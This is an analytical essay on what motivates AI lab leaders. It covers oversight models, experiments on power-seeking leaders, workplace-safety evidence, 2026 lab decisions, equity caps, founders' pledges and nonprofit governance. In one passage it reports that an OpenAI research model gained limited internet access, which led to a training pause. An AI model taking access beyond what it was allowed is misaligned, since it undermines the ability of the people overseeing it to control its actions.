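Suppose a precaution costs a firm $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. A court that fines the firm after every accident must charge at least $20 million to make the precaution worthwhile. A court that fines the firm only after accidents in which it had skipped the precaution must charge at least $10 million. An inspector who has a 50% chance of noticing a missing precaution, whether or not there is an accident, needs to charge only $2 million. If the firm can escape any fine by spending $5 million, only the inspector's fine will work.

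Glaeser and Shleifer used the model to explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. As railways and factories grew, they could do more harm and owe more in damages, but the cost of corrupting a court rose much less. The explanation is plausible, though other political changes in those years could also account for the new agencies. It suggests that an AI lab should not rely only on a board that might dismiss its leader after a disaster. Frequent inspections with smaller penalties would give her less reason to fight each decision.

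A leader can also win over inspectors. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell examined bribes paid to officials to keep them from reporting violations. Such bribes weaken deterrence because they cost less than the penalty, and raising the penalty may not solve the problem. But punishing bribery can help even if some of it continues, because the offender then pays the bribe and also risks a further penalty. A lab could apply this by making interference with an inspector a separate reason to remove its leader, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

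### A leader who thinks the world is safer with her in front

A leader's concern for the public can restrain her without any outside check. Suppose proceeding would cause $10 billion of expected harm to other people, and she would give 25 cents of her own money to prevent each dollar of that harm. Avoiding the harm is then worth $2.5 billion to her, just enough to offset what she would gain by proceeding.

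But a leader may think that pausing is also dangerous. Imagine another leader, who has the same concern for the public but owns no shares and takes no pleasure in control. She believes that if a less careful rival took the lead, the expected harm to the public would be $200 billion higher. Pausing makes this more likely by 0.1, so she thinks it would cause $20 billion of expected harm, compared with $10 billion from proceeding. She values the difference at

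0.25 × ($20 billion − $10 billion) = $2.5 billion.

This is exactly what the first leader gained from her shares and her taste for power, so both leaders would proceed if nobody could stop them.

The second leader's choice depends on her estimate of the extra harm a rival's lead would cause, which nobody can easily check. If her estimate were only $100 billion, the two dangers would be equal, and if it were lower, she would pause. The rival lab's leader may also think his own lab is the more careful one. Both labs would then proceed, although at least one leader must be wrong.

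The threat of removal may affect these two leaders differently. The first loses $20 billion in influence whoever replaces her. The second loses very little if her successor would keep the lab ahead and run it just as carefully, so she might break the rule openly and accept dismissal. But if she thinks the lab would certainly fall behind without her, she would value the loss at a quarter of $200 billion, or $50 billion, and a 20% chance of being caught and removed would be enough to make her obey. The threat therefore works best on a public-spirited leader who thinks nobody else can do her job.

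### Four predictions

The model is useful only if influence-seeking leaders behave differently from leaders who care mainly about money. It makes four predictions that outsiders could compare with what leaders do.

Leaders who want influence should prefer rules that also bind their rivals. If every lab has to pause, Δp falls to about zero, and the leader in the main example gains at most $0.5 billion by proceeding. Suppose a government offered either to pay her company the full $50 billion cost of pausing alone or to make every rival pause too. The payment would satisfy a leader who cared only about her shares. But the leader in the example would still lose $2 billion in influence if she took it, so she should choose the rule for everyone. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Musk all voiced support after Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the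 development of AI capabilities. This fits the prediction, but leaders worried only about safety might have done the same.

If this model is right, safety thresholds will loosen as a lab's lead shrinks. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a three-month pause might lower the chance of keeping the lead by 0.02, and the leader gains $0.9 billion by proceeding. If the rival is a month behind, the pause might lower that chance by 0.3, and her gain from proceeding might be $6.5 billion. She would rather change the rule than break it, since nobody can punish her for a release that the rule allows. In one equilibrium of the race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading lab pauses only until safety or its rival catches up, and the trailing lab always races. A threshold that loosened soon after a rival's release, with no new evidence about safety, would support the prediction.

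An influence-seeking leader can also be expected to seek a say over the people who oversee her. In the example, disarming the check is worth up to $2.5 billion to her, while she gains only $0.5 billion through her shares by proceeding. She may therefore readily accept a strict rule if she can choose who decides whether she has broken it. She should also act early, because a seat on an appointments committee is easier to get before anyone foresees a conflict. A leader who wanted only competent oversight would care about the overseers' expertise but should be willing to let someone else appoint them.

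Finally, the model predicts that such leaders will give up money before authority. The leader's 1% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion, and she values control at $20 billion, so she would surrender the shares if she had to give up one. A leader who valued control at $5 billion would give up control instead. If a board let a leader keep either her equity or her power to appoint directors, her choosing the equity would count against the prediction.

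## How power-motivated leaders behave under constraint

Nobody can assign leaders to AI labs at random, so the strongest tests of the model come from experiments in which ordinary participants lead small groups for a single session. Researchers can measure how much each participant wants power, make the leader's position secure or insecure, and observe how the leader treats the group. These experiments are most relevant to the third prediction, that leaders who want influence will try to weaken the people who could check them. Studies of workplace safety cover real chief executives but provide less evidence about their motives.

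### Leaders who could lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders put themselves before their groups. Participants rated themselves on two motives. Dominance motivation is a wish for authority, whether or not others grant it willingly, and was measured by items such as "I like to give orders and get things going". Prestige motivation is a wish for respect and admiration, and was measured by items such as "I like to be admired for my achievements". The word "influence" covers both. People who score high on one motive tend to score high on the other. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) gives correlations between 0.30 and 0.65 across the laboratory's studies, so those studies estimated the effect of each motive while holding the other constant.

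Some participants then became leaders, with power to direct the group's task, evaluate the other members and decide their pay. Leaders in the secure condition knew they would keep the role. The experimenters told leaders in the insecure condition that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, nobody led, and all members had equal authority and pay.

In one experiment, leaders heard in passing that one group member was especially good at the kind of puzzle the group was about to build. They then chose a director to give instructions, a builder to put the puzzle together, and a timer to hold a stopwatch. Leaders with high dominance motivation whose position was insecure tended to make the skilled member the timer. In another experiment, one person had to leave the group, and these leaders sent away the skilled member and kept one whom the experimenters had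 described as inept. In another, these leaders had clues that would help the group, and they kept most of the best ones to themselves.

Maner and Mead found that most leaders acted in line with the group's goals. Leaders who strongly wanted authority acted against those goals only when somebody else might take their position. Leaders high in prestige motivation favoured the group whether or not they could lose the role.

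This seems to contradict the model, in which the risk of dismissal makes a leader behave better. The difference is probably in what the leader could do to keep the job. In the model, the board removes her for breaking a rule, so she can protect herself by obeying it. In the experiments, the leader might lose the role to someone who performed better, and nobody explained how that would be decided, so holding back the group's best member was one of the few ways to keep it. A board that leaves its chief executive generally insecure may therefore get weaker deputies and no extra safety. It would do better to state exactly which breaches lead to dismissal.

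### What a rival changes

Dominance-motivated leaders stopped sidelining the skilled member when Maner and Mead told them that their group was competing against another one. They gave that member an influential job instead and saw the person as less of a threat.

AI labs are always competing with other groups, so a power-motivated lab leader might manage well and willingly promote brilliant researchers who could one day take over. But the experiments measured only how leaders treated their own groups, and no outsider could be harmed. A researcher who speeds up the next model helps the lab beat its rivals, while one who wants to delay it may seem to be helping those rivals. The experiments don't suggest that competition would make a leader more welcoming to the second researcher.

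Maner and Case also describe two earlier experiments on risk. Leaders who were high in either motive and might lose their position bet less of their earnings on a task. Secure leaders took more risks, whatever their motives. An insecure lab leader won't necessarily be careful with dangerous models, though. The participants could safely protect what they had by doing nothing, but a lab leader with a rival two months behind may see pausing as the riskier choice.

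### How well the findings hold up

Later experiments from the same laboratory found a similar pattern. In *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012), insecure leaders with high dominance motivation chose to stay near a skilled subordinate. In one of its three experiments, they placed their two chairs about 5 inches apart, compared with about 25 inches when nobody led. In other studies, such leaders limited a talented member's messages to the rest of the group, or gave a gifted writer a maths task. These results make it less likely that the original finding was due to chance, but the studies share a lead researcher, a method and a self-reported measure of motive. No independent team appears to have rerun the original five experiments.

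Dominant people may also want more than power. *Cheating at the Top* found that dominance explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did, and that dominant people sought personal advantage even without competition. The paper suggests that they may want power for the resources and freedom from constraints it brings. If so, the fourth prediction, that influence-seeking leaders give up money before authority, would fail for some of the leaders who seem most likely to fit it. The best support for that prediction is still the earlier experiments in which some people gave up earnings to keep control of a decision, though many did not.

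*Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) reported three studies, with 1,246 participants in all, in which people trusted dominant leaders less, gossiped about them more and were more willing to band together against them. In one study, students role-played a negotiation over a merger their managing partner wanted. Maner co-authored the paper, so it is not an independent check either. The findings suggest that opposition could make a dominant leader behave worse, because it makes their position less secure, and insecurity triggered the worst behaviour in Maner and Mead's experiments. Ronay and colleagues also note that leaders who seek prestige sometimes put approval ahead of the group's interests. How such a leader would behave at an AI lab would depend largely on whether the people they want to impress admire caution.

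### Exaggerating a threat

Barclay and Benard's independent study *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013) used a different design, with real money and no questionnaire about motives. Its 66 participants played 20 rounds of a game in groups of three. One member held a privileged position and received 80 lab dollars each round, while the other two received 50. Everyone could put money into a common fund, which grew by half and was then shared equally. Each round carried a risk that the whole group would lose its earnings, and every lab dollar in the fund reduced that risk by half a percentage point.

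Who held the privileged position depended on how much money the players kept. If the two ordinary members together kept more than the privileged member did, one of them took over. So the privileged member benefited when the others gave generously to the fund, because they had less money left to challenge for the position.

Before anyone contributed, each player could secretly pay to change the risk that the computer announced. Each dollar moved the announced risk by five percentage points without changing the true risk. Players almost always paid to raise the announced risk. Privileged members spent 2.5% of their money on this, compared with 0.9% for the others. The average privileged member spent two dollars a round, which raised the announced risk by ten points and led the other two members to contribute about three dollars more between them.

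A second experiment, with 96 new participants, comes closer to the model. In half the rounds, players competed for the privileged position as before, and in the other half the computer reassigned it at random, about as often as players had lost it in the first experiment. Privileged members spent $1.85 a round on raising the alarm when they could influence who held the position and $1.33 when they could not. The risk of losing the position was roughly the same in both halves, so a general fear of losing it cannot easily explain the extra spending. They spent more when it could protect their position, as the model implies a leader would who can neutralize a check on their power.

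Barclay and Benard thought the players who manipulated were not trying to help the group, since a generous player could have given the money to the fund. The players who contributed least also tended to manipulate the most, though this difference was only marginally significant. The players were competing for 30 extra lab dollars, worth three real dollars, rather than for lasting influence.

Lab leaders often justify moving fast by pointing to a less careful rival. These warnings may be true, but the experiment gives a reason to check them against evidence from outside the lab, because a leader whose position depends on them has a motive to exaggerate.

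### Powerful executives and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are a useful comparison for AI safety because preventing them takes time and money, and other people suffer when a company skimps. US companies also have to record these injuries, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces.

Workplace injury data suggest that powerful leaders do not generally sacrifice safety. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2021) used 31,924 yearly observations of individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Companies whose chief executives had more structural power, meaning power from their formal position, had fewer injuries and illnesses and fewer days away from work. Chief executives with more expertise also had safer workplaces. The paper's explanation is that a low injury rate is a private benefit to the chief executive, and that powerful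 chief executives are better at making employees take safety seriously.

Ownership was the exception, with injuries more common where the chief executive's power came from owning shares. This may be because a large shareholder keeps more of the money saved by cutting corners, as in the model, but the result would fit equally well if the reason were that a chief executive with a large stake is harder to dismiss. Companies with safe workplaces may also be more willing to trust their chief executives with power, in which case the power would not be the cause of the safety.

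A study of executives' childhoods offers some evidence about cause and effect, since children don't choose whether to live through a disaster. Companies led by people who had lived through severe natural disasters when young had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies, according to the researchers' account in Claims Journal (2026). Further tests did not support risk aversion as the explanation, and the researchers suggest that early hardship had made these executives more concerned for others. Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* reports that the difference was larger where the chief executive was powerful. Boards still chose these executives, perhaps partly for their values, but the pattern fits the idea that power lets leaders act on what they already care about. *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) likewise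 found fewer injuries under chief executives who focus on avoiding harm than under those who focus on gains.

The field evidence does not support weakening every powerful leader. A lab whose chief executive cares about safety could become more dangerous if the board gave some of the chief executive's authority to directors who cared mainly about growth.

I would be a stretch, though, to apply the injury results directly to frontier AI.

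*Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?* (2024) found safer workplaces under chief executives whom outsiders perceived as greedy, and a weaker relationship where the chief executive was insulated from outside reactions. That suggests some executives are careful because they expect blame. Injuries happen every year and a regulator counts them, so a chief executive who neglects safety soon has a bad record that others can see. But an AI lab can release a dangerous model without any visible harm for a long time, and during that time its leader may get only the credit for being first.

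### When a target is close

The second prediction was that safety thresholds loosen as a lab's lead shrinks. The closest test among ordinary companies involves profit forecasts, where investors can severely punish a narrow miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

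Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 12% higher in the first group, according to Magelssen (2017). These companies had also increased employees' workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

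Injuries were higher at companies where a small saving could decide whether they met their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The comparison with both groups makes this evidence persuasive. If injuries had risen only because business was good and everyone was busy, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most, and if the cause had been struggling companies neglecting safety, those that missed should have.

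A lab with a rival just behind it is in a similar position, since a few weeks of testing may decide which company is first. But the parallel supports the second prediction only indirectly. The managers Caskey and Ozel studied may have been protecting their bonuses, jobs or reputations, and a leader who cared only about money would have cut the same corners.

### The labs' decisions in 2026

Several decisions the AI labs made in 2026 could serve as tests of what motivates their leaders. For each decision, we can ask whether a leader seeking influence, one seeking profit and one seeking public safety would have acted differently. These are company decisions, though, and a chief executive may have argued against one that the company then announced.

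In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reads its later share filing as suggesting that it feared losing to rivals. A leader who wanted influence would drop such a commitment because pausing alone would mean losing rank, and one who wanted profit would drop it to keep customers. A public-minded leader might keep it as an example to others, or drop it in the belief that a less careful lab would otherwise take the lead. Since all three might drop the commitment, Anthropic's decision does not show which motive its leaders had.

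Anthropic's later conduct is a little more informative. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development and committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. An influence-seeking leader should be reluctant to let outsiders watch so closely, so this counts somewhat against that motive. It would count for more if someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators, and if the evaluators could stop a release instead of leaving the company to decide what to do about the problems they find.

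Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

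The September pause, made without waiting for rivals, is only weak evidence against influence-seeking because it lasted just eleven days. If the leader in the model's main example gains $2.5 billion by ignoring a three-month pause, she gains about $0.3 billion by ignoring an eleven-day one, assuming that the costs grow in proportion to time. If control is worth $20 billion to her, a 1.5% chance of losing it would be enough to make her pause. A profit-seeking leader would also pause, to avoid lawsuits and lost customers if the model did damage, and so would a public-minded one, perhaps for longer. Short pauses after an alarming incident are therefore reassuring evidence that a lab can stop, but little evidence of why its leader agreed to. A pause of several months, with a rival close behind and no incident in the news, would be a much better test of the leader's motives.

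Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 may reflect market conditions as well as a willingness to sacrifice money for safety. He told Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But Ma notes that the New York Times reported in June that the company was already leaning towards a delay. A top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The war in Iran had also unsettled markets.

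A profit-seeking leader would have delayed OpenAI's IPO to get a better price. A leader who wanted influence might also have delayed it, because a private company answers to fewer outsiders, although he would have had to do without the money a listing raises for computing power. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". A public-minded leader could have said the same. The delay fits the fourth prediction because it postponed money and preserved discretion, but Altman owned almost no shares, so he had little money of his own at stake.

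The last case is a judgement by critics. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also cited the February change. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, by the organisers' count. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have all had the same objection.

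The statement identifies a real tension between what Anthropic says and what it does, but any of the three leaders could produce it. One might be using the warnings to gain standing, another to reassure customers, and the third might sincerely believe that the most worried lab ought to reach advanced AI first. All three would want to give an eloquent reply, so such a reply would not help us tell them apart. A leader who wanted to stay in front would never consider a lead large enough to pause, but a public-minded leader should be willing to state in advance how large a lead Anthropic would need to pause alone, and to let someone else judge when it had that lead.

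## What giving up equity changes and what it leaves

AI labs have tried to make themselves more trustworthy by limiting how much money their leaders or investors can make. Altman runs OpenAI without owning shares in it, OpenAI used to cap its investors' and employees' returns, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity. Each arrangement weakens the link between a lab's value and someone's personal wealth, but none limits the influence of the person in charge.

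| Arrangement | Conflicts that go or shrink | Conflicts that stay |
|---|---|---|
| No shares (Altman) | The leader hardly gains when a risky release makes the lab more valuable | Influence, stakes in companies that deal with the lab, colleagues' shares |
| Capped returns (OpenAI's former structure) | Investors and employees at the cap gain nothing from a further rise in value | Influence, investors' strategic aims, profits from side deals, the interests of anyone still below the cap |
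| Shares pledged away (Anthropic's founders) | The founders will keep only a fifth of what their shares earn | Influence, the remaining fifth, concern for the causes the money will support |

### What Altman owns

Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that his very small exposure to OpenAI comes through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

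Altman has much more money in companies that deal with OpenAI. Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine, and Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gave values for several of them.

| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy supply |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A deal with undisclosed terms |
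| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A deal with undisclosed terms |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million when it listed in 2024 | A 2024 content partnership |

The size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. If the Cerebras contract doubled that company's value, Altman would gain $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Helion matters far more because he owns about a third of it and, since it has no revenue, its value depends heavily on what customers and investors expect.

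In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On paper, his stake would have grown by about $9 billion. He may still have believed that OpenAI needed the electricity, and the paper gain would have been hard to turn into cash. But owning OpenAI shares would not have removed the conflict of interest. If he had owned 1% of OpenAI and Helion had turned out to be worthless, his part of the $500 million loss would have been $5 million.

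The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the person leaves the decision to others. Altman testified that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, which he said covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to the technology news site GeekWire. Recusal took away his vote on the deal, but he had already helped to put it on the agenda. He had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. By his own account, he spends a large part of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion's board.

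Altman took part in OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit. He said the deal arose from mediation after a threat of legal action, that the board asked him to participate because he knew the most about it, and that the board would approve the final terms. Other people from OpenAI were in the room. A board can reasonably want its best-informed person to take part, but a chief executive who has invested in a company for years will often be that person, so the same reason would apply to many of the deals where recusal is most useful.

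Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's board now handles such cases. The House committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote that after Altman's return in 2023 the new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details. He asked for its documents and a briefing. His letter also cited reports that some employees had avoided an internal discussion channel about the Helion investment for fear that their messages might end up in court. If those reports are right, the board may not have heard from the staff best able to judge whether the price made sense.

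None of this shows that Altman did anything wrong. The letter was a request for information based on press reports. At the trial, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Altman's outside investments could also affect his view of safety rules. A fusion company such as Helion is worth more if AI labs keep building data centres. If an industry-wide limit on computing power reduced Helion's value by 10%, Altman would lose about $165 million, even though OpenAI would keep its rank among AI labs. A short pause would have a much smaller effect, since Helion has yet to produce commercial power. But a leader with holdings like these has a financial reason to oppose even rules that bind every rival, which an influence-seeking leader should find easiest to accept.

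His colleagues have a much more direct interest. Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns a stake worth about $30 billion in a company valued at $852 billion, according to WTOP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, so a $50 billion fall in its value would cost him almost $1.8 billion. He also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, which makes him a less independent check on Altman's outside deals.

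*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who have a large stake in a lab's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, then gave equity to the people and companies they most needed to keep. A chief executive without shares still needs them to stay, so if they want a release, he has a reason to approve it even when he would not profit from it.

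### Why capping returns is hard

OpenAI capped investors' returns in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Its first round of investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Later investors reportedly had lower caps, including a rumoured 20 times for the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

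The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the cap was meant both to share the wealth that advanced AI might create and to change how investors and employees behaved. Most people will give up some money to protect others, but a large enough payoff might tempt them to stop caring about safety. The cap was supposed to keep payoffs from getting that large.

Weiss doubts that capping returns works when investors want something other than a financial return. In 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups. Such investors often want early access to the technology, or customers for their chips and cloud services. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cloud company that wants a better model for its own products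 will press for a fast release whether its return is capped at 20 or 100 times its investment.

Shareholders can also profit by doing business with the lab. They might overcharge it, but Weiss points out that even a fair contract weakens a cap on their returns. A chip supplier with capped shares can keep earning money from every new data centre after its shares have stopped paying. A chief executive who has no shares in the lab but owns part of its power supplier can also profit from each new data centre.

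His other objection is that a cap can make investors oppose safety measures that would be good for the company. In his example, two people each own half of a start-up worth $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, because it prevents lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average the feature adds $5 million. An owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. The other owner's view depends on the cap (amounts in millions of dollars):

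| Cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if value falls | Payout if value rises | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | −2.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 45 | 60 | +2.5 |

At $500 million the cap makes no difference. At $5 million the owner is indifferent, so even slight concern for the public would win his support. The problem arises at $50 million, where he bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain. Weiss concludes that capped owners will be less willing to give up value today for the chance of more later, a trade many safety measures require. An investor who has nearly reached the cap would rather sell now than pay for a year of testing that makes the company safer and more valuable.

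But if the managers proposed a dangerous release with the same odds and payoffs as in the table, the owner with the $50 million cap would oppose that too, while the uncapped owner would vote for it. Weiss accepts that a cap brings owners closer to the public when a decision would enrich them at the public's expense. A cap near the expected payout makes owners dislike gambles in general, and whether that helps depends on which gambles the lab is considering. It might well help at a lab whose main danger is racing towards an enormous prize.

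However, a cap at that level is hard to keep. A limit of 100 times is irrelevant while a lab is small, and it may start to bind just when the lab's decisions become dangerous. By then investors have a strong reason to get rid of it. Weiss cites a report that OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on removing the cap within two years. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, it announced that all equity holders now had the same ordinary stock, which would rise in value with the company. Critics say OpenAI has not disclosed what, if anything, remains of the caps. If investors did bargain them away, that suggests they expected the caps to cost them money.

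The cap had no direct effect on Altman, who had no shares. It might even have appealed to a leader who wants influence, because profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit instead of leaving the organisation, and a leader with a seat on the nonprofit's board would have had a say in how to spend them.

### What Anthropic's founders would still gain

The pledge by Anthropic's founders applies to shares worth about $20 billion per founder. Giving away 80% would leave each of them with about $4 billion, and together they would give away around $112 billion.

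In the earlier model, the leader gained $0.5 billion through her 1% stake, plus control worth $2 billion to her, by ignoring a three-month pause. If she gave away 80% of her shares and didn't care what happened to them afterwards, her gain from the stake would fall to $0.1 billion. Her total gain from ignoring the pause would fall from $2.5 billion to $2.1 billion, a reduction of 16%.

It would remove less if she cared about the causes she had promised to support. Let w be the value she puts on a dollar given away, compared with a dollar she keeps. Her remaining interest in the company's value is then

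s × (0.2 + 0.8w),

where s is the fraction she owned before the pledge. If w is 0.5, she will treat the company's losses as if she still owned 0.6% of it, and a $50 billion fall will feel like losing $300 million. If w is 1, the pledge makes no difference to her decision. A founder who already has everything he wants to buy could easily care as much about the money he gives away as about the money he keeps.

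This motive would be admirable, but it could still make a pause harder. A founder might reason that the $16 billion he has pledged could save many lives, and that a delay that halved the share price would halve that number. His arithmetic would be right, but it would also give him a charitable reason to play down a risk that other people would bear.

The recipients may end up with a conflict of interest too. Suppose an Anthropic founder gives shares to a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The group's budget would then rise and fall with the share price, and a report that led to a pause would cost it money. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own public benefit fund. Any safety researchers who came to rely on that fund would face the same problem unless the fund sold the shares first.

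The founders could reduce these conflicts by selling the pledged shares soon and giving the cash to trustees who choose the recipients without them. They would also lose some influence, because choosing where $112 billion goes is a form of power. They would keep their controlling vote either way.

### The long experience of nonprofits

Nonprofits operated without shareholders long before AI labs existed, so they offer a longer test of what happens when nobody can own the profits. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, defines a nonprofit as an organization barred from distributing its profits to the people who control it. A nonprofit can make a profit and pay reasonable salaries, but it has to put whatever is left over into the work it exists to do.

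Hansmann thought the ban on nonprofits distributing profits was useful where customers or donors could not judge what they were paying for. Someone who gives money to feed people in a distant country cannot see whether the food arrives. The owner of a for-profit relief agency could deliver less and keep the difference. The manager of a nonprofit has less to gain from doing so, which gives donors a reason to trust the nonprofit. Safety at an AI lab is similarly hard to judge, because the public cannot see how carefully the lab tested a model.

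Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, whose work on regulators and courts came up earlier, turned this into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, also from 2001. In their model, the head of a nonprofit can still enjoy a surplus, but only indirectly, for example through a better office or a lighter workload. A dollar taken this way is worth less to her than a dollar of cash. Let d be its value, somewhere between 0 and 1. She lowers quality only if

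d × the money saved > what it costs her conscience.

Suppose a founder could save $1 million by skipping a test that no customer would miss, and she would pay $600,000 to avoid the guilt. If she owned an ordinary company, she would skip the test. If she ran a nonprofit and each dollar it saved were worth only 40 cents to her, the saving would be worth $400,000 to her, so she would do the test. Customers who understand this will pay more to a nonprofit, so even a fairly selfish founder may choose to start one.

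Glaeser and Shleifer's model leaves out influence, and adding it changes the result. If skipping the test also put the organisation ahead of a rival, and she valued the higher rank at $300,000, she would gain $700,000 in total and would skip it. The ban on distributing profits makes money worth less to her because she cannot take it home, but it does not change the value she places on rank and authority, which were never going to be distributed.

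The ban also directs any surplus back into the organisation, which may suit a leader who wants to run something larger.

A 2006 study of American nonprofits by John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi gives some reason for concern about what happens to the surplus. They estimated how large an endowment each organisation needed for its activities and treated anything above that as excess. Saving for future growth did not explain the excess well. Chief executives, other officers and directors earned more at nonprofits with excess endowments. This looks like Jensen's problem of free cash flow, except that nonprofits have no shareholders to ask for the money back.

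The study is a warning that leaders without equity can still benefit from an organisation's wealth, but higher pay does not prove that these managers were serving themselves. A rich nonprofit may pay more because it is harder to run or because it hires better people, and some boards keep large reserves in case of a bad year.

Research by the economists Tom Chang and Mireille Jacobson comes closer to the question of a costly safety rule. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California ordered hospitals to strengthen or replace buildings that might collapse, but gave them no money to do so. The cost depended heavily on the ground beneath each hospital, so similar hospitals faced very different bills for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their management. This makes the comparison much better than most in this field.

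Hospitals at greater seismic risk were more likely to close, whoever owned them. Among those that stayed open, for-profit hospitals hardly changed their mix of services. Private nonprofits expanded profitable services, such as neonatal intensive care, while public hospitals cut back on care for people who could not pay. The nonprofits' expansion suggests that they had not been maximising profit before the rule, because if they had, they would already have expanded those services. So giving up the right to distribute profits probably changes how an organisation behaves.

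The nonprofit hospitals still needed money, and when safety became expensive, they looked for more revenue. An AI lab under nonprofit control might similarly release products sooner to pay for testing. The hospitals are also weak evidence about whether nonprofits choose safety on their own, since the state required the work and could close buildings that failed, although lawmakers later postponed the deadlines.

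### Who should be paid in cash

Despite these limits, giving up equity has advantages. In the model, taking away a leader's shares was sometimes enough to make her obey if she cared little about control. A chief executive without shares may also be more believable as an adviser. Weiss points out that overseers who know less about the technology than the founders do may block a safe product because they suspect that money has biased the founders' advice. Giving up equity removes one reason for suspicion, although in Altman's experience, people became suspicious because he had no equity.

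The advantages of giving up equity are greater for the employees who assess whether a model is safe. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an online essay circulating by September 2024, observes that almost everyone at AI companies receives much of their pay in shares, including the people whose job is to warn of danger. The shares will probably fall if the company stops releasing models, so an evaluator who recommends stopping may lose a large sum. The essay proposes paying evaluators in cash instead.

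Suppose an evaluator has $4 million in shares, and blocking a model would cut the company's value by 5%. If her warning got the model blocked, she would lose $200,000. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent an accident that would destroy the company, but that reason outweighs the loss from blocking the model only if the chance of such an accident exceeds 5%. If she thought only of her shares, she would approve a model with a 1% chance of destroying the company. The 5% threshold is the same whether she owns $4,000 or $4 million of stock.

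Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity suits them because money is a large part of their conflict of interest. It is a small part of a chief executive's. Unlike most evaluators, she might become famous by approving a release, and changing the form of her pay wouldn't alter that.

Shares also give a chief executive a reason not to overspend, as in the earlier data-centre example. Evaluators do not decide how much the company builds, so a lab can take away their shares without encouraging overspending.

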